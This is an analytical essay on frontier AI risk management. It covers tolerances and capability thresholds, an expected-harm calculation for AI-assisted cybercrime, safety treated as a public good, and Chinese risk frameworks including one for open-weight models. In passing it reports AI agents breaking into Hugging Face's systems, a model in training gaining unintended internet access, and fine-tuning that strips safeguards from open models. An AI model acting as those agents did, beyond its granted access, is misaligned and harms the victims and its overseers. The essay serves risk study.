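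A company could do most of this before the final training run, when it has no release date to meet. Researchers can roughly forecast a model's performance from the computing power used to train it, so the developer can guess which thresholds the model will cross and start on the security measures early. Each risk would have a named manager responsible for it, and a chief risk officer who isn't responsible for any of the risks would challenge the managers' decisions.

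The plan is incomplete for the most capable models. Campos and colleagues expect that, beyond some level of dangerous ability, a developer will need positive evidence that its model won't cause harm, for example from examining the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that as of early 2025 nobody had a method that gave strong guarantees of this. A company could therefore write down its risk tolerance and the level of ability at which it would need such evidence, but it would have no adequate way to provide it.

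### Where developers depart from ISO 31000

ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard for organisations of any kind, puts these steps in a fixed order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows that order to identify where frontier AI practice differs from established standards. The table compares each step with what developers commonly do.

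| Step | What the standards ask for | What AI developers commonly do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Define the scope and decide how much risk is acceptable | Set capability thresholds |
| Identification | Find the sources of risk, possible events and their consequences | Select a few severe domains and write threat models |
| Analysis | Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | Test what the model can do |
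| Evaluation | Compare the estimate with the limit set in planning | Compare test results with the threshold, then judge whether safeguards suffice |
| Mitigation | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable | Apply the safeguards that the threshold triggers |

A developer sets its capability threshold before testing, in line with the standards, but the threshold only triggers the next decision. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable after the model is finished, when a competitor may be about to release its own. The British nuclear industry decides in advance what risk is acceptable. It treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

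Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and leave out conditions outside the model, such as the number of attackers and what they want. If the number of ransomware gangs doubled next year, the same model with the same safeguards would be more dangerous, but its position relative to a capability threshold wouldn't change. It is also hard to say how strong a safeguard should be without tying it to a particular accident or attack.

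A fixed limit on total risk would catch small increases that add up over time, which may be the best argument for a tolerance. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. AI developers make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, but some compare a new model with their own last model or a competitor's. Small additions can then build up unnoticed, as with Microsoft's moving baseline for biology. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem in their discussion of baselines.

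The standards don't fit frontier AI perfectly either. A safety engineer normally starts from a product's intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuses. Both lists are short for an aircraft, but a general-purpose model can do tasks as different as drafting a contract and debugging a power station's software. Most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems. A developer that wanted to follow ISO 31000 would still have to invent much of the content.

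The EU's Code of Practice already commits the companies that sign it to model the path from a system to large-scale harm using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### The expected-harm formula

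Anterola and colleagues have published one of the few calculations that outsiders can check line by line. For each type of attack, they estimate:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack to get the harm that AI adds. They multiply that total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers. It is a small fraction for access limited to vetted customers, because vetting keeps most criminals out. It is 2 for open weights, because users can remove the safety training and build the model into automated tools.

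AI can raise any of the three terms by letting more people attempt an attack, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making a successful attack more damaging. Capability tests are mainly relevant to the second term, the chance of success.

An attack usually takes several steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, because only attempts that succeed at one step reach the next. Anterola and colleagues give seven uncertain steps for taking over a company's network, with chances of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 600 get into the network, 300 of those run the attacker's code, and 210 of those gain the higher privileges they need. About 84 complete all seven steps, so the attack works only about 8% of the time even though each step has at least a 50% chance of success.

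The same arithmetic explains why threat modellers look for bottlenecks. A model that made the 50% step certain would double the attacker's overall chance of success, while one that made the 90% step certain would raise it by only a ninth.

The probabilities of steps can't always be multiplied together. Where an attacker has two ways in, such as a phishing email or a software flaw, the attacker fails to get in only if neither works. If each works 30% of the time, independently of the other, the attacker gets in 51% of the time. A modeller who leaves out the second route will underestimate the risk.

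The probability for each step must also be the chance of success among attackers who passed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to pass all five steps of an attack, and the other half would fail at every one. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the five rates gives about 3%, but half the attacks would succeed. A similar error is easy to make with AI, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

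### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the method works. Without AI, criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. With an AI model on public release, they make 1,500 attempts a year and 2% succeed. The developer could instead restrict the model to approved users, which would cut the added harm by 70%. The developer will tolerate at most $50 million of added harm a year. The last column shows a more capable model that raises the success rate to 4%.

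| | Without AI | With AI, 2% success | With AI, 4% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Total harm | $50m | $150m | $300m |
| Harm added by AI | none | $100m | $250m |
| Added harm with gated access | none | $30m | $75m |
| Against a $50m tolerance | | Under | Over |

The company can release the first model to approved users but not the second. It can also work out its paired indicators. At a 2% success rate, access controls must cut the added harm to half or less, and at 4% they must cut it to a fifth or less. If its controls can cut the added harm to 30% at best, the company can accept a success rate of up to about 2.9%. That figure is a capability threshold whose origin the company can explain, which most developers can't do for their own thresholds.

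The example also shows a weakness of expected harm. An expected $50 million a year could mean ten ordinary attacks every year or a 1% chance of a single $5 billion disaster. The formula treats these as equal, though safety frameworks exist because of the second. Campos and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the chance of damage above a certain size. Anyone who uses the expected-harm formula for catastrophic risk needs such a limit too.

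### The $67.9 billion estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They started from $500 billion a year in cybercrime without AI, divided it among ten types of attack, and estimated how much such a model would add to each. If the public had access to the model, they estimated the total increase at $67.9 billion a year.

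| Form of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8bn |
| Public access | $67.9bn |
| Public access with stronger safety filters | $39.3bn |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32bn |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01bn |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To get below it, a developer would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the Californian figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

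They adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, so that breakdown is illustrative too. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and other attacks by less sophisticated criminals. By their method, a model that could never complete the 32-step test attack on a simulated network would still add $49.9 billion in harm. The estimate therefore depends little on the advanced hacking ability that the companies' cyber thresholds are about.

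For attacks on large companies, they assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the test attack on a simulated network in six of ten runs. But their seven-step calculation of roughly the same probability gives 8%. They acknowledge the gap but don't resolve it. The simulation is a poor guide to how often criminals would succeed against real defenders, so 60% may well be too high.

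Another choice makes the estimate too low. The calculation applies AI's higher success rate only to the extra attempts that AI brings about, but existing criminals would presumably use the model too. If everyone who sends phishing emails succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion rather than the paper's $19.2 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' own use of AI, which makes the estimate too high. When Anterola and colleagues assumed that better defences cancelled all the added harm from the simpler attacks, $18.25 billion remained.

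The conclusion about public access holds even if these estimates are well off. If cybercrime without AI cost only $100 billion a year, the lowest figure they consider plausible, public access would still add $13.6 billion. The central estimate would have to be almost 70 times too high for the added cost to be below $1 billion. The figure for vetted customers, which a developer needs when deciding how strict to make its vetting, is much less certain. It assumes that vetting leaves only 0.1% of the exposure to the least skilled criminals and 9% of the exposure to hackers at the level of a nation state, and no measurements support either number.

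Anterola and colleagues also propose a capability threshold for cyber, which a model crosses once it can complete the whole test attack. They say the case for this threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate, because the ability was new in 2026 and they consider that reason enough for stronger safeguards. So even in the domain with the best data, they chose the threshold much as a developer would, and used the harm estimate to explain why it matters. Campos and colleagues want the tolerance to determine the threshold, which it doesn't do in this calculation.

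### Why biology gets no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues keep the formula but choose not to put numbers in it. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, which can show that an estimate is wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has seen the whole chain of steps succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses about all three, but they have no outcomes to check them against.

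Tests don't fill the gap, because models have already reached the top of some tests of biological knowledge and other tests cover only one stage of an attack. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering every stage, but outsiders can't repeat them. A controlled study by RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans that people made with and without help from an earlier generation of language models. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but it scored each plan as a whole, so it gives no figure for any single step.

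Multiplying the chances of getting through each stage gives a somewhat reassuring result, because an attacker's overall chance can't be higher than the chance of getting through the hardest stage, however good the planning. Language models help most with planning and other work that depends on information, while the later stages need materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this for long. An attacker may have several ways around a difficult stage, and automated laboratories and specialised design software are starting to make the practical stages easier.

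They do describe the evidence that would justify a threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates many times. The threshold would take effect if the results near the top of the range showed, for example, that the model doubled the chance of success and helped mostly in the hard practical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates. The developers' thresholds agree most in biology, which is also the domain where they are hardest to replace with a tolerance.

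### Asking experts

Where data are missing, risk modellers ask experts for estimates in a formal process called expert elicitation. In the Delphi method, the experts make their estimates separately, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their own. Jackson and colleagues describe how Murray and colleagues, also largely from SaferAI, turn each set of estimates into a range of possible values, then repeatedly draw one value at random from every range and calculate the harm. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. Anterola and colleagues skipped this step, so most of the inputs to their $67.9 billion figure have no range.

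Disagreement between experts can easily change the decision. In the worked example, suppose one expert thinks the model would leave the success rate at 1% and another thinks it would raise it to 4%. The added harm with gated access is then either $7.5 million or $75 million. The success rates differ by a factor of four, but the harm differs by a factor of ten, and the tolerance lies between the two harm figures. Averaging the experts' estimates would give the company a single answer but hide their disagreement about whether to release the model.

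Suitable experts are also scarce. Estimating how much a chatbot would help a ransomware gang, for example, requires an understanding of both. Workshop participants discussed using professional forecasters, who are often well calibrated on general questions, but it is unclear whether that skill carries over to technical ones. The cheapest option is to have language models make the estimates instead. Barrett and colleagues modelled a set of cyber scenarios in 2025, and a panel of human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them.

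Jackson and colleagues are interested in simulated experts but wary of them. Studies have found that simulated experts give coherent and plausible estimates, but those estimates may still be inaccurate. Asking language models how dangerous language models are is also somewhat circular, and the problem gets worse if a more capable model can infer the purpose of the questions. Human panels should at least check a sample of the answers before a company relies on them in a release decision.

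### Estimating disasters that have never happened

Analysts can estimate the probability of a rare disaster without a record of past ones. Nuclear engineers faced much the same difficulty that AI developers cite when they argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts broke the disaster into smaller failures that they could observe, put a probability on each, and combined them.

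This approach only partly works for AI. Pumps and valves in a reactor have failure records, and engineers can list most of the ways the reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers can't make such a list for general-purpose AI, because the same model works in too many settings and its behaviour is hard to explain. Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, so an estimate for this year's attacks may be useless next year.

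A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of and had time to analyse, so workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. To show that an AI model is within a tolerance, a company needs an upper bound. If the estimated harm from five scenarios adds up to $30 million a year and the tolerance is $50 million, the company knows only that those five are acceptable. Adding detail to each scenario doesn't help and may make the estimates worse, since every new input is another guess.

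Jackson and colleagues reply that risk models can be useful before they are accurate. Several groups could build separate models of the same risk and compare them. Even if the groups disagree by a factor of ten about the total harm, they may agree that vetting customers would prevent more of it than a better filter would. Analysts can change one input at a time to find out which guesses matter most, then gather better evidence on those. They can also test parts of a model. For example, an uplift trial with novice hackers can test the estimate for one step of an attack, though not for the whole attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with its evidence, and revising the model when a new AI system or a new kind of attack casts doubt on an assumption.

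These are good reasons to build risk models, but weaker reasons to set a tolerance. A company can know that one safeguard beats another without knowing whether either is enough, which is what a tolerance is meant to determine. Campos and colleagues concede in their own paper that existing methods can't yet rigorously show that the required safeguards would keep risk below the tolerance. Their concession carries some weight because they advocate the method. The two papers on open problems aren't wholly independent of those advocates, since Papadatos is an author of both.

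Even so, the developers' alternative has the same gap. A company that releases a model without estimating the harm has still decided that the harm is acceptable, and it has given others less written reasoning to criticise. For cyberattacks, a rough estimate with stated assumptions seems better than none, as long as nobody treats the $67.9 billion figure as a measurement. For biology, a company would do better to keep its capability threshold for now and use the risk model to decide what to test next.

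### Who may set a tolerance for the public

The question of who should choose the limit would remain even with better estimates. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, and say regulators should set it through a democratic process. An epidemic that a model helped cause could kill people who never used the model. People who live near a nuclear plant are in a similar position, and they don't have to rely on the plant's owner to decide how much risk is acceptable.

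No regulator has set such a number for frontier AI. California's law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but sets no limit on its probability. Until a regulator acts, Campos and colleagues propose that each developer publish its own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, perhaps with a cost-benefit analysis. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that such an analysis would work well here, because it copes badly with deep uncertainty and with harms to the public that are hard to price. They mention proposals to put the question to panels that include people outside the industry.

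A company that publishes a risk tolerance gives outsiders something definite to dispute. But if it also builds the risk model and picks the experts, it could reach the answer it wants by raising the tolerance, choosing more optimistic experts, or leaving out a scenario. Outsiders would see a higher tolerance but might not notice the other two changes, so a published tolerance is of limited use unless the company also publishes the main assumptions behind its estimates.

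The risks that individual developers accept also add up. If six developers each accepted a 1% chance per year of causing a particular kind of disaster, and their risks were independent, the public would face a chance of nearly 6% per year, even though each company had stayed within its tolerance. To keep the total at 1%, the companies or a regulator would have to divide that 1% among the developers, and no developer can work out its own share without knowing how much risk the others are taking.

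## The case for shared and open risk management as a public good

If no developer can work out its own share of an acceptable total risk, the obvious remedy is for developers to manage the risk together. They probably won't do so unprompted, and the standard economic explanation is that safety has some features of a public good. A stable climate is a public good because one country can benefit from it without leaving less for the rest, and even a country that never cut its emissions benefits. Ocean fish are not a public good, because each boat's catch leaves fewer for the others, and neither is an academic journal, because its publisher can charge for access.

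*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little and free-ride on what others spend. Safety measures also take time, which puts a company at a disadvantage in a race. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements were slowing its model releases.

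People mean different things when they call AI safety a public good. Blomquist and colleagues compare several international statements. One, from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Venice, is about safety protocols and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration of the same month is about scientific understanding, and a Chinese working report is about the ability to govern AI. For a developer's decisions, a more useful distinction is between safety knowledge, one company's safeguards, and freedom from catastrophe.

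### Knowledge, safeguards and freedom from catastrophe

Developers can share safety knowledge, such as threat models and test methods, without losing it themselves. If one company works out how to test whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, every other developer can use the method too. But the company can also keep the method secret, so it becomes a public good only once someone publishes it. Blomquist and colleagues describe some safety research as a "best-shot" good, meaning that one breakthrough is enough for everybody. Some safety knowledge is already public. METR (2025) put a template safety framework, written for a hypothetical developer, into the public domain. Meta says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that it hopes publication will encourage research into better risk management.

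A company pays for its own safeguards and can keep the software to itself, but those safeguards also benefit people who never use its products, and competitors who would suffer from the public anger and new laws that follow a disaster. Where the danger is an accident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, each company's safeguards reduce the public's risk. In the earlier example of six developers that each accept a 1% risk per year, the public's annual risk would fall from about 5.9% to 4.9% if one of them eliminated its own.

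People ultimately want freedom from catastrophe, which nobody can sell to some and withhold from others. When the danger is deliberate misuse, that freedom may depend on the least careful developer. If five equally capable models refuse to help an attacker and a sixth helps, the attacker will use the sixth, and the other five companies' safeguards will have prevented very little. Blomquist and colleagues call this a "weakest link" problem and compare it to disease control, where an outbreak that one country misses can spread to all the others.

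This comparison has some support. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer that controls all access to its model can make it very secure, though not perfectly so, without great difficulty. Getting every developer to do this is harder. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades in its summer 2026 index to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so the weakest companies are spread across the United States, China and Europe.

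A careless developer adds to the risk of misuse only if its model is capable enough to help someone cause harm. When the most capable models belong to careful companies, their safeguards protect the public, at least until a less careful company catches up. That delay helps if others use it to prepare.

### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers shows why developers can install too few safeguards even when everyone would gain from them. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to install safeguards that cost the installer 4. Each developer's safeguards spare both developers a loss of 3, because a disaster at either one would bring lawsuits and lost customers to both.

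| | B installs safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A installs safeguards | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| A does not | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Neither gains or loses |

If B installs safeguards, A avoids a loss of 3 without spending anything. If A installs them too, it avoids another loss of 3 but pays 4, so its net gain falls to 2. If B doesn't install them, A would pay 4 to avoid a loss of 3. Either way, A is better off by 1 if it doesn't install safeguards, and the same is true for B. So neither installs them and both gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had.

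A penalty of more than 1 for going without safeguards would solve this, whereas a promise would not, because each company does better by breaking it. Cheaper safeguards would also work. If the companies shared their test methods and monitoring software, and this cut the cost from 4 to 2.5, each would install safeguards for its own benefit, without any agreement. This may be the best practical argument for sharing knowledge, since it needs no regulator. A company with more to lose might also act alone. If A would lose 5 in a disaster instead of 3, it would install safeguards at a cost of 4 whatever B did.

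Suppose instead that attackers move to whichever model is unprotected, so safeguards achieve nothing unless both companies have them. A company that acts alone loses 4. If both act, each avoids a loss of 6 and gains 2 overall, so neither has any reason to stop. A promise can be enough here, provided each company can see that the other has kept it. Published assessments and a common way of measuring therefore do more good in this version of the game than in the first. But with twelve developers instead of two, one that refuses can undo the work of the other eleven.

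Both versions leave out harm to the public. If safeguards cost each company 7 in the first game, the two companies would agree to go without them, because safeguards at both companies would save each one only 6. They would do so even if a disaster would cost everyone else 100. Cooperation between developers can fix the harm they do to each other, but it gives them no reason to consider harm to anyone else.

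The leading developers have said that the safety each can achieve depends on the others. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will reduce risk for society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI takes other developers into account when it assesses marginal risk. These statements are a good reason to campaign for common rules, but they can also become an excuse to drop safeguards, since a company has less reason to keep safeguards that it believes achieve little alone.

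### Doubts about the label

Much of Blomquist and colleagues' paper is about the label's drawbacks, and they do not advocate for it. Their main worry is that it spreads responsibility too widely. A few companies and governments create most of the risk and have most of the power to reduce it. If safety is called a global good that everyone should contribute to, those few can more easily avoid blame for doing too little.

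Freedom from catastrophe is a public good, but each developer still has to put safeguards on its own models, just as a factory owner has to fit a filter even though clean air is a public good. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of an epidemic, for example, but only a model's developer can train it to refuse requests for help making a dangerous virus.

The "safety-capability paradox", as Blomquist and colleagues call it, is harder to deal with. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can help a developer detect bad behaviour and also build a more capable model. A company that gave away this research might strengthen a rival, and a government might object for military reasons. Companies may also present ordinary improvements as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can separate some safety work from capabilities fairly cleanly, including tests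 for dangerous behaviour, monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They doubt that developers can do the same with research into aligning advanced models or making them more reliable. The work that is easier to separate is therefore a sensible place for developers to start sharing.

Expecting companies to share their safety research could also reduce how much of it they do, because a company that must give its results away has less reason to pay for them. Governments often deal with this problem in basic science by paying for the research themselves. Developing countries are concerned that safety requirements written elsewhere could delay their access to AI. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but don't all carry the same burden.

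### What developers would share

A shared taxonomy, an agreed list of risks with agreed definitions, would let people compare one company's findings with another's, but none exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on three domains of sudden, severe harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, sorts risks into five much broader areas, which include damage to public information and gradual effects on jobs and education. Developers can't resolve this difference by refining definitions, because the two lists reflect different views of what risk management is for.

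Common minimum thresholds would go further. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for every company, which any company could make stricter for itself, and one procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. The threshold is of little use without the procedure. Two companies could adopt the same hacking threshold and still reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models if one gave its model good tools and ten attempts while the other allowed a single attempt without tools.

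For misuse, Anterola and colleagues base the floor on expected harm, which gave them a rough figure for cyberattacks and none for biology. They use a different method for AI that automates AI research, because such AI could worsen many risks and has no single path to harm. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, find its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. If the best score normally rose by 12 points a year, for example, a model that gained 12 points in two months would be a strong candidate for crossing the threshold. They say this floor covers the wording that all three leading companies use.

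That makes it the easiest threshold to agree on, but it seems to have two weaknesses. It detects only acceleration, so a fast but steady pace would never cross it, even if safety research fell further behind every year. It also detects acceleration only after it has happened, which leaves little time to respond if the acceleration is sharp.

Developers could also publish full risk assessments, including ones that outsiders carry out. An early example is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek commissioned the work but, according to Concordia AI, did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it didn't depend on the outcome. The arrangement is notable because the Future of Life Institute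 had found no safety framework at DeepSeek a few months earlier. However, DeepSeek chose its evaluator, and if the model dates from 13 August, as its name suggests, the public waited more than three months for the assessment.

Sharing incidents and near misses is probably the easiest of these proposals to carry out. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as the configuration mistake that gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access in September 2026. Other developers that isolate their models similarly could check their own settings as soon as they heard about it. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, which are too rare to learn from, and each one reveals a weakness before it does much damage.

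The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most had done better at setting up institutions than at evaluation or verification. The assessment covers governments, and companies may share more in private, but outsiders and smaller developers can't learn from that.

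### A framework written for many developers

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tried to write a complete method that any developer could use. They released the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework covers six stages: risk identification, threshold setting, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

The thresholds come in pairs. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presented the idea as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests, while one above it would need much stronger evidence of safety. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

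The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied version 1.0 to recent models and put none of them in the red zone.

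To decide which zone a model belongs in, evaluators consider three things together. The deployment environment is where and under what controls people use the model. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless employee or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible.

Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. If a bank's security team uses it on an isolated computer, the main threat is probably a mistake or a dishonest employee, and the model may need little beyond normal supervision. If the developer sells access to anyone and connects the model to the internet, criminals can also use it and exploit the flaws it finds, so it needs much stronger safeguards even though its capability is the same.

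This partly answers the criticism by Ziosi and colleagues that capability thresholds ignore conditions outside the model. A developer could move a model from green to yellow because more criminals had started to use AI, even if the model had not changed. But there is no formula for combining the three factors, so two developers using the same method could weigh them differently and put the same model in different zones.

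### When anyone can download the model

Much of version 2.0 assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on checking customers' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. None of these work on a model that runs on someone else's computer. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues adapted the method to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.ai, which releases such models.

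They keep the same red and yellow lines but want an open-weight model to count as crossing them at a lower level of capability. All three factors support this. The deployment environment could be anything from a hospital to an anonymous server. The threat sources range from ordinary users to well-funded teams, with no way to screen them. An ordinary user needs little skill, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for anyone to use.

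Capability tests usually examine what a model does with its safeguards on, but an open-weight developer has to test what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after further training. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers attack their own models before release by retraining them for harmful tasks or editing their weights. They cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed.

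They add a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screen every request for dangerous sequences, society can tolerate a model that knows more biology. Openness can help by giving defenders capable models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company analysed the attack with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

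Resilience is difficult to use as a threshold, though. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a developer that judges resilience by its own country could release a model that is dangerous elsewhere. For a risk that crosses borders, such as an epidemic, the least prepared country may matter most. Tse and colleagues leave the overall decision to a "holistic judgment" and don't say how much lower the capability threshold should be. OpenAI uses the same phrase for its own decisions, and such a judgment is hard to check in either case.

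The zones keep their names but lead to different decisions.

| Zone | Version 2.0 | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Release the weights, if the risk from altered copies is acceptable too |
| Yellow | Release with stronger safeguards and controls on use | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
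| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, others must limit the damage |

The yellow zone changes most. Tse and colleagues point to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order is sensible because each step before the last is reversible. But Z.ai helped write the framework, and this account comes from its own release statement, so the example shows that staged release is possible but not how well Z.ai did it.

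Safeguards for an open-weight model have to survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and few do. Researchers have found that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can undo methods meant to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it.

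Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort where a release adds little to what attackers can already get. But the baseline rises as closed models improve, so an ability that was alarming in 2026 may get only light checks a few years later, even if closed models with that ability still have safeguards that the open one lacks. Tse and colleagues also recommend regular reviews of how small increases in risk add up, which would help if the reviews could lead to stricter thresholds.

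Once a model's weights are public, the platforms that host them become the main remaining place to check users and remove altered copies. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm. Their document consists of recommendations, and co-writing them does not commit Z.ai to adopting them as company policy.

### Too early, or too low

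The industry could adopt shared standards too soon. Ziosi and colleagues list many parts of frontier risk management on which experts have no consensus. Sharing also makes mistakes worse, because a bad biology test used by every company would mislead all of them at once and give everyone false confidence, rather than misleading only the company that designed it.

Supporters can reply that developers need not standardise everything at once. They could collect the evidence that Anterola and colleagues want for biology in a common format, without agreeing on a limit. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear and aviation safety developed nationally before countries agreed on international standards, which gave regulators time to learn from different approaches. The objection is a good reason to delay common limits in biology, but not to keep test methods or near misses private.

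Others worry that if every developer has to agree to a standard, the least willing one can insist on weak terms. Each company could still do more than the minimum, but in the first version of the game, a company loses more than it gains by doing so, so most will probably stop there. Careful developers might also use a weak standard to justify dropping their own stricter rules.

A modest minimum standard can be valuable where attackers choose the weakest model. Suppose a strict standard would cover five of six capable developers, while a moderate one would cover all six. Under the strict standard, attackers could easily turn to the sixth developer's model, so the moderate standard may prevent more attacks. For accidents, the strict standard could easily be better, because each company's precautions reduce the total risk. A common minimum standard therefore makes most sense for misuse, and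 it should not replace the stricter measures companies already take against losing control of their models.

### Who writes the rules

Large companies could write standards that keep out smaller ones. When the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state-owned newspaper China Daily accused them of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the newspaper compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

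The editorial was about slowing development, which is a bigger demand than sharing tests. Chinese officials don't reject cooperation itself. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), said that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists openness and joint governance among its principles. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. The dispute seems to be mostly about who sets the rules, which is a reason to include Chinese developers from the start.

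Cost is a more ordinary barrier, since a testing programme that large developers can absorb would seriously burden a start-up. A capability threshold exempts most small companies, whose models are far below it, and free templates and test tools reduce the cost for the rest. A newcomer with a dangerous model should still have to pay for safeguards, but public money could cover some of the testing. Competition law also gives newcomers some protection. Huijts (2026), in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks European law may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they don't obstruct new entrants.

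### What to disclose and what to keep secret

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a developer found and fixed a dangerous ability may reveal how it trains its models. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could receive sensitive details and pass on only what others need. An intermediary might confirm that a safeguard works without explaining the training method behind it. This protects trade secrets reasonably well. Companies could still label embarrassing results as secrets, so the intermediary would need enough access to tell the difference.

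Publication can also help attackers. A good threat model for a biological weapon identifies the step where most attempts fail and the kind of help that would get someone past it. That information would be useful to an attacker as well as a developer. Publishing test questions can make later models' scores less meaningful, because the questions can end up in those models' training data.

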